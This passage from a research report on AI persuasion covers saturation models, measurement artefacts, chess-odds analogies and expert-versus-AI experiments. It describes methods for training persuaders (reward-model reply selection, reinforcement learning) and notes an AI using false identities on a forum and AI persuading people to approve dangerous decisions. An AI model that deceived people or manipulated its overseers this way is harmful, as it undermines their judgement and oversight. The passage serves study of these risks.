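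| 50% | 1 | 0.58 | 36.7% | 13.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.2 | 83.9% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 57.4 | 98.3% | 0.7 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 579 | 99.8% | 0.1 |

The training protects about 13 people in every hundred from a persuader who would otherwise win over half of a group, but fewer than one in a hundred from a persuader who would otherwise win over 99. The trained people still have their defences in the second case, so resistance can stop mattering without any new mechanism, hypnotic or otherwise.

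In the model, the saturation point also depends on the protection, so anyone who says that resistance no longer matters has to specify which kind. Saturation can reasonably be defined as the point at which a given protection lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point. For a protection with an odds ratio of 0.58, that happens once the persuader succeeds about 98.6 percent of the time. For a much stronger one, with an odds ratio of 0.1, it happens only at about 99.9 percent.

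The number of people who have to agree also matters. If an AI system needs permission from 100 people who decide separately, and each has a 99 percent chance of saying yes, it gets all 100 approvals about 37 percent of the time. If everyone does the training, that falls to about 18 percent. Training that barely protects each person therefore still halves the chance that all of them approve, which is a good reason to require several approvals for dangerous decisions. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, so it fails if the first few people to give in help to persuade the rest.

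The average success rate can also be misleading, because it can hide saturation in part of a group. If everyone in a group has a 50 percent chance of giving in, the training lowers the average to 37 percent. But an average of 50 percent could also come from a group in which half the people are already at saturation and give in 99 percent of the time, while the other half give in 1 percent of the time. The same training would lower that group's average only to 49.4 percent.

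The model's weakest assumption is that a protection has the same odds ratio against every persuader. A warning about crude flattery might do nothing against a system that flatters subtly. Refusing to talk works equally well against every persuader and amounts to infinite resistance in the model. If one person in five never starts the conversation, no persuader can succeed more than 80 percent of the time.

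In the expert comparison, 48 percent of the people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to AI. If these people are about equally resistant to persuasion, current systems are near the middle of the curve, where a given amount of extra resistance makes the most difference.

### Smooth gains that look abrupt

Researchers can also create a threshold by the way they measure. AI researchers argued at length about this after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller models lack, and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, developers may get no warning.

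A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the average number of wrong digits falls by half a digit each time, while the share of fully correct answers goes from 3 percent to 8, 17, 33, 59 and 100 percent. A researcher who counts only fully correct answers therefore sees little improvement at first and then a sharp rise.

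Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. OpenAI's GPT-3 family seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly when the researchers counted correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong symbols in each answer. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities abruptly by choosing a suitable measure.

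The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. A hidden score rises gradually as models grow, but the test reports only whether the score is above some cut-off, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses it.

Persuasion studies that count converts have the same problem. Suppose that people's ratings of a policy follow a bell curve, that each new AI system raises the average rating by another 5 points, and that people vote for the policy if they rate it above 50. The table compares a group with similar views (a standard deviation of 5 points) with a more divided one (20 points).

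| Average rating | Share in favour, similar views | Share in favour, divided views |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 31% |
| 45 | 16% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | 84% | 60% |
| 60 | 98% | 69% |

Persuasive strength increases by the same amount from each row to the next. In the group with similar views, support goes from almost nobody to almost everybody, and someone who saw only the votes might conclude that AI had gained a new ability around the third row. In the divided group, the same systems increase support gradually.

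Such a jump can be harmful even though it is an artefact. Elections, signatures and purchases are all-or-nothing, so a town that votes to close its swimming pool loses the pool even if the average opinion moved by only 5 points. But the jump isn't evidence that the persuader started to work in a different way.

Some jumps in AI ability remain even with better measurement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and found that scores still began to improve only once the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs with different random starting points and found that results on an addition task formed two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. Barez, Wu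 and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

A threshold in persuasion would therefore be more credible if it appeared in continuous ratings as well as in counts of converts. But a smooth average wouldn't rule out a threshold. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's overall error can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly, because the changes happen at different times and average out. Similarly, each person's deliberative control might hold up well until a persuader reaches a certain strength and then collapse, with that strength differing from person to person. The average effect would then rise smoothly even though no one lost control gradually.

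### The argument from games

People who expect irresistible AI persuasion often reason from games. Their argument has three premises:

1. Persuasion is a skill, as chess is.
2. The skill has headroom, meaning that a persuader could be far better than the best human.
3. Enough skill defeats any resistance.

If all three are true, a sufficiently skilled AI system could persuade anyone of anything. This conclusion is about saturation, and it leaves open whether the system would persuade people by hypnosis or by very good arguments.

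Persuasion is a skill, though sceptics argue that much of what looks like skill is circumstance. Few famous politicians have risen to power in more than one political environment, and success in sales depends heavily on finding the right customers and approaching many of them. Some cases are hard to attribute to luck, such as US president Lyndon Johnson's talent for winning people over. Experiments give better evidence than biographies because persuaders who are assigned targets at random can't pick the easy ones. In the expert comparison, AI won over more of the people who began opposed than any group of human persuaders did. This suggests that skill is real, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between a chess master and a beginner.

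**Human persuaders probably haven't reached the limit of the skill**, because no single person has all the strengths of the best ones. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, has a low limit. Two careful children can play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw with them. If ten persuaders could each win over a different tenth of the population, an AI system that had learned all ten styles and could match them to the right people would win over everyone, without being better at any one style than the human who uses it best. It would have to work out which style to use before the target lost patience, though, and some styles may not transfer. Part of a cult leader's appeal, for example, may come from having a body and a room full of followers.

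Practice is another reason to expect that AI could become more persuasive than humans. A salesman might have tens of thousands of conversations in a career, while the company behind a popular chatbot can learn from millions and see which approach worked on people similar to a given user.

But the feedback is much noisier than in chess. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and know the result of every one, while a persuader can't learn how humans react by talking to itself. Even a person who says "you've convinced me" may only want to end the conversation politely. More important outcomes also take longer to observe. If AI companies can't easily measure persuasion, they can't easily train for it, and persuasive skill might lag well behind skill in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer.

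Evolution gives another reason to doubt the comparison with chess. Our ancestors' survival never depended on chess, so it isn't surprising that computers could far surpass us at it. But their survival did depend on persuading other people and on not being talked out of food, mates or status. Human persuaders may therefore be closer to the best possible performance than human chess players were, and human targets should be good at resisting. This argument is weaker when the persuader is a machine, because our defences evolved against people. For example, a thoughtful 600-word reply is a sign of goodwill from a human, who had to spend an hour on it, but a chatbot can produce one with almost no effort.

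The premise that enough skill defeats any resistance is the most doubtful, mainly because someone can resist a sales pitch by closing the laptop, whereas a chess player who walks away from the board loses. People also adapt by noticing strange behaviour, warning each other and becoming suspicious, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a computer program works on every copy until someone fixes it.

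A chess game also ends at checkmate, and the loser can't change the result later. Someone who has been persuaded can still talk to a friend the next day and change his mind, and the large fall in AI's effect after several months shows that something like this often happens. A persuader who needs lasting support has to persuade the target repeatedly, or get an irreversible action, such as a bank transfer, while the target still agrees.

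The persuader's information and possible moves are limited too. In a text conversation, an AI system receives only what the target types. Someone typing 40 words a minute for nine minutes without a break would produce 360 words, which is little material for finding a weakness unique to that person. The system's words also can't provide physical comfort, a job or a ride home. Caplan gives the example that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right about ten words, but the example is less reassuring about an AI companion that someone has talked to every day for three years, including about what he is ashamed of.

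Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Some people who believe in superhuman persuasion include bribery and blackmail, which makes it much easier to believe that nearly everyone has a breaking point. Critics often picture a normal conversation that changes their minds as if by magic. They also tend to attack the claim that AI could persuade anyone of anything, but a system that could persuade most people of most things would already be alarming.

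### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides evidence on whether enough skill overcomes any disadvantage, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting with fewer pieces. titotal tried this against the chess engine Stockfish, with about a one-in-a-million chance of winning an ordinary game. When Stockfish started without a queen, titotal won about nine games in ten, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces. Without two bishops, Stockfish was about even with titotal. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played another 30 before winning one.

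So a queen was worth more than a lead of over 2,400 rating points. titotal concludes that a large enough disadvantage makes a task too difficult for any intelligence. This supports the sceptics, since the target's freedom to leave might be as big an advantage as an extra queen.

Stockfish was a poor test of the limit, however. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is far behind it does little to set traps that only a human would fall into. Volunteers have since built versions of another program, Leela, for playing with missing pieces against imperfect humans. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games when Leela starts without its queen. That is more than a thousand rating points above titotal. Leela does better with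 the same handicap because it has learned what mistakes its opponents make.

Smaller handicaps aren't enough even for the best players. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, played 16 fast games with an extra knight and lost 13 of them. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without one knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 points to 14.

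Humans did much better against Leela when they had more time to think. In the Jerusalem tournament, they had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at its usual fast pace without a rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, which gave it a performance rating of 2321. In fast games against top grandmasters with the same handicap, its performance rating had been 2909. The tournament's organisers estimate that a player rated about 2400 would score 50 percent against it in the slow games. By Elo's formula, the same player would score about 5 percent in the fast ones. If persuasion is at all similar, a night to think might protect people better than a lot of training.

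Handicaps also help strong players more than weak ones. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, the freedom to end a conversation probably helps someone a great deal if they notice when it is going wrong, but very little if they are lonely and would rather stay.

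We can't use the comparison to work out how strong a persuader would have to be to overcome that freedom. Chess players can count the pieces on the board and play hundreds of games with the same handicap, but nobody has a comparable scale for a target's advantages.

### A ladder of persuasive power

Arguments about superhuman persuasion are more productive when people specify how much persuasive power they mean. One scale from online discussions runs from below human level to complete control of behaviour. The table leaves out the lowest level, which AI has already passed. Each of the other levels requires something different to be true.

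| Level | What the persuader could do | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a good car salesman or a relative who really wants something | Words can make up for the gifts, company and status that humans offer each other |
| Charismatic leader | Give people new aims and get them to devote their lives to a cause | Charisma is a skill that works outside the circumstances in which famous leaders rose |
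| Personalised mass persuasion | Do this to many people at once, with a different approach for each | Tailoring adds a lot to ordinary targeting, and the system can reach the people |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things far out of character, by means that nobody understands | There are principles of suggestion that humans haven't discovered and that work on unwilling people |
| Arbitrary control | Cause any action a body can perform | The right text or sound exists for each action, and the system can find it |

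AI has clearly become as persuasive as an ordinary human in controlled text conversations, where nobody can offer gifts or company. In everyday life, people can still persuade through their relationships. A mother can get her son to send flowers because she will be sad if he doesn't, while he could more easily ignore a chatbot that expressed disappointment.

It is harder to say whether charisma would transfer to a machine. Rasputin greatly influenced the last Russian empress, partly because she believed he could heal her son's haemophilia. Others at court were not won over, and some of them murdered him. If most charisma depends on finding people with the right need at the right moment, an AI system couldn't produce it on demand, but it could still talk to millions of people and wait for those who have that need.

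An AI system that is already charismatic needs little extra skill to carry out personalised mass persuasion, since it can run many conversations at once. It is unclear how much personalisation adds. Advertisers and political campaigns already divide people into groups, and if about a hundred profiles capture most of the differences in how people respond, tailoring the approach to each person would add little more.

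The evidence from humans weighs against the idea of hypnotic persuasion. Hypnosis seems to work mainly on suggestible people who are willing to go along with it, and it doesn't get them to do just anything. Persuading someone who doesn't want a car to buy one may be a different problem from persuading someone who does, not just a slightly harder one.

Arbitrary control is very unlikely to be achievable through text. The argument that it could be is that every action starts from some state of the brain, so anyone who could produce that state could produce the action. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to add light-sensitive proteins to the neurons and shine light directly on the brain. Computer scientists can also find harmless-looking inputs that make an artificial neural network give a chosen output, but having a complete copy of the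 network helps them greatly. An AI system has no such copy of the brain of the person it is talking to. Even if it had one, the brain might be too chaotic to predict for more than a moment, or require too much computation to simulate.

The ladder ranks persuaders by how extreme their results are, not by how much control their targets lose. A swindler who talks a widower out of his savings with a false story about a sick child ranks only at the level of an ordinary human. He may succeed with one person in a thousand, but the widower still fails the review test once he learns there was no child.

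## AI systems against expert human persuaders

The evidence that AI is now more persuasive than human experts comes mainly from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Most earlier studies found AI and human persuaders about equally effective, and the design of those studies helps explain why AI later did better.

### Earlier comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 SD in AI's favor, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). But results varied across the studies far more than chance would explain. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

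Few early studies used professional persuaders. One that did, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg and Ibrahim, 2026), tested political messages on 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages rivalled those of professional political consultants and were more persuasive on some issues.

Other teams tested conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 had a clear lead over humans only when it received details about its opponent, such as age, gender, education and politics. With those details, it was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the pairs that were not tied. The study does not establish that the personal data made the difference. After the team found a calculation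 error, their *Author Correction* (2026) reported that the gap between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it was not statistically significant. The team had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the human debaters wrote more than it did.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders were ordinary participants. Quiz takers followed the advice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67.5 percent of questions and that of human persuaders on 59.9 percent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

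Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each further question, mostly because people stopped believing Claude when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

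Human callers clearly outperformed AI callers in one study of debt collection by phone. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and the rest to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less, and the gap was about 12 percent of the overdue balance. They also got fewer promises to repay, and borrowers were more likely to break the promises they made to AI callers. The AI callers dated from around 2021, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. But the task was harder than those in most persuasion experiments, because the callers had to get borrowers to pay their own money.

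### The 2026 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. The persuaders included 132 randomly chosen laypeople, 87 laypeople selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 debaters of world-championship standard and 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations for various causes.

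The experts had time to prepare and good reasons to try hard. The researchers let experts choose their issues and research them in advance, and offered cash bonuses of £1,000. Each debater held about five practice conversations with real participants. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

The researchers compared the debaters with six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They instructed the models to persuade by providing information, which earlier experiments had found to be the most effective strategy. This instruction gave the models better starting advice than the debaters had, since the debaters got no feedback on how persuasive they had been until the second experiment.

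In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, leading the debaters by 6.0 percentage points and the canvassers by 5.9 (confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). Its advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups of targets examined.

Canvassers, whose job is to win over strangers, did no better against AI than debaters, who win by persuading judges rather than the person they are arguing with. In 71 percent of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. AI led by 6.0 pp in those conversations too, so the humans didn't lose simply because they all competed on facts.

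No individual human did better than AI. The researchers compared 318 individual estimates with AI's average, counting 43 debaters twice because they took part in both experiments. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's ability precisely. The small differences between persuaders within the same group are more informative. The researchers put the typical spread at 0.7 pp. If that is right, a debater three standard deviations above the average debater would gain about 2 pp, a third of the gap with AI.

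Such a small spread is odd if persuasive skill varies as much as skill in chess, where a master and a beginner are more than a thousand rating points apart. People may differ less in persuasive skill than we tend to think, or a short typed chat with a stranger may keep good persuaders from using most of their skills. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the format is a poor test of the best human persuaders.

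### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment tried to close the gap from both sides. First, the researchers gave the 43 returning debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. According to Clark, they could also read the AI's instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the target's opinion.

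Second, the researchers capped the length of some AI systems' messages and delayed their delivery, matching the length and delay to the debaters' averages in the first experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Distance behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 pp |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 pp |
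| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

Coaching seems to have narrowed the AI's lead over debaters by about a third, though the figures for coached and uncoached debaters come from different experiments. Slowing the AI eliminated its lead over the coached debaters.

The researchers think speed matters because it lets AI fit more information into a conversation. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and slowed AI made about 12. When the AI was slowed, targets' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by about half as much.

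Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, information density also accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and humans. Liu and colleagues had instead suggested that Claude was more persuasive partly because it used words of total certainty, such as "completely". But in the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

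The evidence for information density is weaker than the evidence for speed and length. The researchers randomly assigned the limits on speed and length, so those limits caused the drop in persuasion. They did not vary the number of claims separately, and the drop in claims was only one of several changes that came with shorter, slower messages. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping length and speed the same and varying the number of claims.

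We also don't know why more claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is on it. The first two are compatible with deliberative control. In the third, people respond to the number of claims instead of their content, so they could fail the reasons test. Whether the claims also have to be accurate is a separate question.

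Speed and length could also explain many of the earlier draws. A single written message gives no advantage to a fast writer, and Salvi and colleagues' instructions kept GPT-4's turns to a sentence or two. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude won and wrote about five times as much per chat as the human persuaders. But the models in the earlier draws were also older, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

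### Whether speed counts as skill

Speed is part of the skill in a timed contest such as blitz chess, where a player keeps a title even if they would lose a slower match. Persuaders also have limited time, because the target will listen for only so long, and whoever makes the better case in 14 minutes has won. On this view, slowing the AI down handicaps it unfairly.

We don't usually count writing speed as skill at persuasion, and with about the same number of words and writing time, AI was no more convincing than a coached debater. The experiment's rules also slowed the humans. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste, or assign several people to one conversation.

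Both comparisons fit the definition of the expert threshold, which requires the same conditions for AI and humans. AI has crossed the threshold if "the same conditions" means the same amount of the target's time, but it has only matched the best-prepared humans if the phrase means the same number of words at the same pace. The comparison by time is a better guide to what AI could do in practice, because nobody running a persuasion campaign would slow their system down to human pace.

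The comparison by words is a better guide to whether AI persuasion could become superhuman in the way AI chess is, because an advantage in speed can't keep growing. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take nearly nine minutes to write. AI already sends one in under a second, so writing faster would help it very little, and the remaining limit is how much the target can read.

Going from 12 to 37 claims seems to have added about 4 pp. If each tripling adds that much, gaining another 4 pp would take about 110 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every eight seconds. Few people could read that fast, let alone consider each claim. To become far more persuasive in a conversation of this length, AI would probably have to choose better words, and it showed no sign of doing that better than coached humans in this experiment. Newer models, or instructions designed for short messages,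 might do better.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI's lead extended to behaviour. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The experiment used the same charity, so the canvassers knew the cause. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Targets could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

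People who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had a neutral chat, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The increase with AI was about three times as large, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Clark's summary gives a difference of 10.8 pence because it describes the June version of the paper, which Hackenburg and colleagues have since revised.

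In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real ones. The criticism is fair because AppcoUK's 22,583 earlier donors had given an average of £36.50 each, and people may think much harder about giving away that much than about giving away part of a bonus they have just received. The experiment shows that AI can have an advantage in changing people's actions as well as their ratings, but not that it would be three times as effective at raising larger sums.

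It's also unclear whether speed explains this result. The donation experiment didn't include a slowed AI, and earlier work had found that conversations packed with information do less to move people to political action. Targets rated AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods they were asked about. The largest difference was in helping them plan how they would act, followed by leading them from small commitments to larger ones. But people who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything.

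### How long the advantage lasts

Five to ten months after the conversations, most of AI's effect on opinions had faded, and its lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

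The follow-up also offers a rough check on how people had been persuaded. AI kept about 14 percent of its original effect, and the human persuaders kept about 5 percent. Psychologists have found that changes of opinion made without much thought tend to fade faster. If AI had won by overwhelming people with text before they could think of counterarguments, its effect should have faded faster than that of the humans, who wrote short messages and left long pauses.

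This counts slightly against the idea that AI persuasion is shallower. But the true share for human persuaders could be anything from zero to about a quarter, and the researchers hadn't planned the follow-up when they designed the experiments.

Because the effects fade, a campaign that talked to voters the night before an election would gain far more than one that talked to them ten months earlier. Regular conversations might sustain or even strengthen the effects, but these experiments don't test that.

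### Distance from saturation

The same data show that AI is far from the saturation threshold. About half of the people who initially opposed a position were still unconvinced after a conversation with some of the most persuasive systems researchers had tested.

The logistic model gives a rough estimate of AI's advantage over human persuaders. AI's success rate of 48 percent with these opponents means odds of 0.92, and the human groups' rates of 24 to 34 percent mean odds of 0.32 to 0.52. AI's advantage is therefore about 100 to 190 Elo points, which in chess is the gap between a strong club player and a slightly stronger one. The chess program Stockfish is about 700 points ahead of Magnus Carlsen.

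If we define saturation as a success rate of 98.6 percent, the level at which the short training exercise described earlier would stop making much difference, AI would have to gain about another 750 points to reach it. That is four to seven times its present lead over humans. This estimate depends on the model's simplifying assumptions, especially that the opponents are about equally hard to persuade.

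The results of Liu and colleagues' quiz suggest the same. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, it succeeded only 45.7 percent of the time, even though quiz takers who worked alone got about 30 percent of the answers wrong. Some quiz takers went along with Claude on every question, while at least one did so on only one in ten.

### Conditions of the result

AI has been more persuasive than human experts in short typed conversations about policy and small donations, when there was no limit on how much or how fast it could write. The targets were paid volunteers who were talking to strangers and didn't know whether their partner was human. Each of these conditions could have affected the result.

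People are often persuaded by someone they already trust, such as a friend who asks them to vote or a doctor who recommends an operation. Neither the AI systems nor the debaters started with that trust. Humans might also be more persuasive in person or by voice, but Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so the improvement may be small.

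The experiments also didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. The nearest evidence on sales comes from Tannenbaum (2026), whose company made the AI sales agent being tested and has an interest in the result. *Selling in the Wild* reports a trial of the agent, Javo, on 20 websites where human staff already answered customers by chat. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26 percent of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who talked to a human.

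That result is a draw, though Javo cost 1.8 percent as much per conversation as the human staff. Javo had trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across the full trial of 100 websites, it did about 22 percent better than a general-purpose model with the same tools, so an ordinary chatbot might well have lost to the human staff. Unlike the targets in the political experiments, Javo's customers knew they were talking to a machine.

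Linch thinks that AI's overall persuasive ability, including building relationships and influencing large audiences, is still between that of an average person and an average professional, mainly because AI persuasion seems to have affected the world less than one would expect if it were better than professionals. This is a reasonable guess about persuasion in general, but it's weak evidence against the experiments, because a system that is very persuasive in conversation can still have little influence if few people discuss with it the topics on which it could change their minds.

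Laboratory tests can also underestimate AI, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that a manipulator would ignore. Linch describes an OpenAI test in which people rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit debating forum, placing it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model on the forum itself without telling its users, and it reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. But the two studies used different measures, and the AI's comments in the Zurich study also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor.

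## How persuasive effect grows with model size and training

AI's lead over human experts is small compared with the distance left to saturation, so it matters how fast persuasive effects grow as developers build larger models and train them better. If growth speeds up, or jumps once models reach a certain size, today's results are a poor guide to the next few years. Two large studies have measured how persuasion grows with model size, and neither found that growth sped up or jumped.

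### Larger models

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues. Then 25,982 Americans rated their agreement with a position, most of them after reading a single message. The open models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers gave them all the same short training in following instructions, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and assumed that each had 300 billion parameters.

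A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points (pp). The effect rose by 1.26 pp for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 pp for every tenfold increase in size. Each added parameter therefore contributes less as models grow. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds about 2.9 pp, but the next 2.9 pp takes another 630 billion. More flexible curves didn't fit the data better than this logarithmic one.

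Basic message quality explained most of the gain. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged two or less out of three persuaded nobody, while the largest models got full marks. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion. The best models already had the highest possible score, so the researchers expected single messages to stop getting more persuasive soon. They were tentative about this conclusion because something else about the models could have affected both the scores and the persuasion.

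Larger models might be able to make more use of their abilities in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, which covered 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models by training compute, the number of calculations used in a model's initial training. By outside estimates, training the largest model took about 64,000 times as much compute as training the smallest.

Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). It added 1.83 pp among open models that the researchers had trained for chat in the same way, but only 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies had post-trained, meaning trained further after learning from raw text, by their own methods. Again, a flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line. The company models were few and differed in many ways, so their flatter line is weak evidence that size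 has stopped mattering.

Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. They were about the same size, but the March 2025 version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which probably took far more compute. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that this gap is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so the experiment can't show which part of the post-training was responsible.

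### Training models to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. Their most successful method had four steps:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with the people's ratings.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o, called a reward model, to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how much the person's view would change.
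3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

Choosing between a model's possible replies added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to the effect of the open models. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 to 9 pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the companies' models, the average gain was only 0.63 pp. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are so similar that choosing between them makes little difference. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

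Choosing from more replies also brings diminishing returns. If the effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.9, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. So a persuader that wrote 1,000 replies instead of 20 would gain less than twice as much, even if the reward model ranked them perfectly.

The method can also only select from replies the model would already have written. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making replies that receive a high reward more likely. It could in principle teach a model to write things it would almost never have written before.

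Most attempts to train persuaders with reinforcement learning use simulated listeners. Liu, Shen and colleagues (*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, 2026) trained a persuader on conversations with another language model. After every turn, they estimated the listener's beliefs from its internal probabilities, which let them reward individual moves instead of only the final outcome. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models did better against simulated listeners, and that persuasive power grew disproportionately when models could adapt their strategy over several rounds.

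This apparent upward bend comes from simulated listeners and may not carry over to people, or even to other models. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), where AI models tried to sway each other's decisions, larger models had more influence mainly in groups of identical models. In mixed groups, size gave no consistent advantage.

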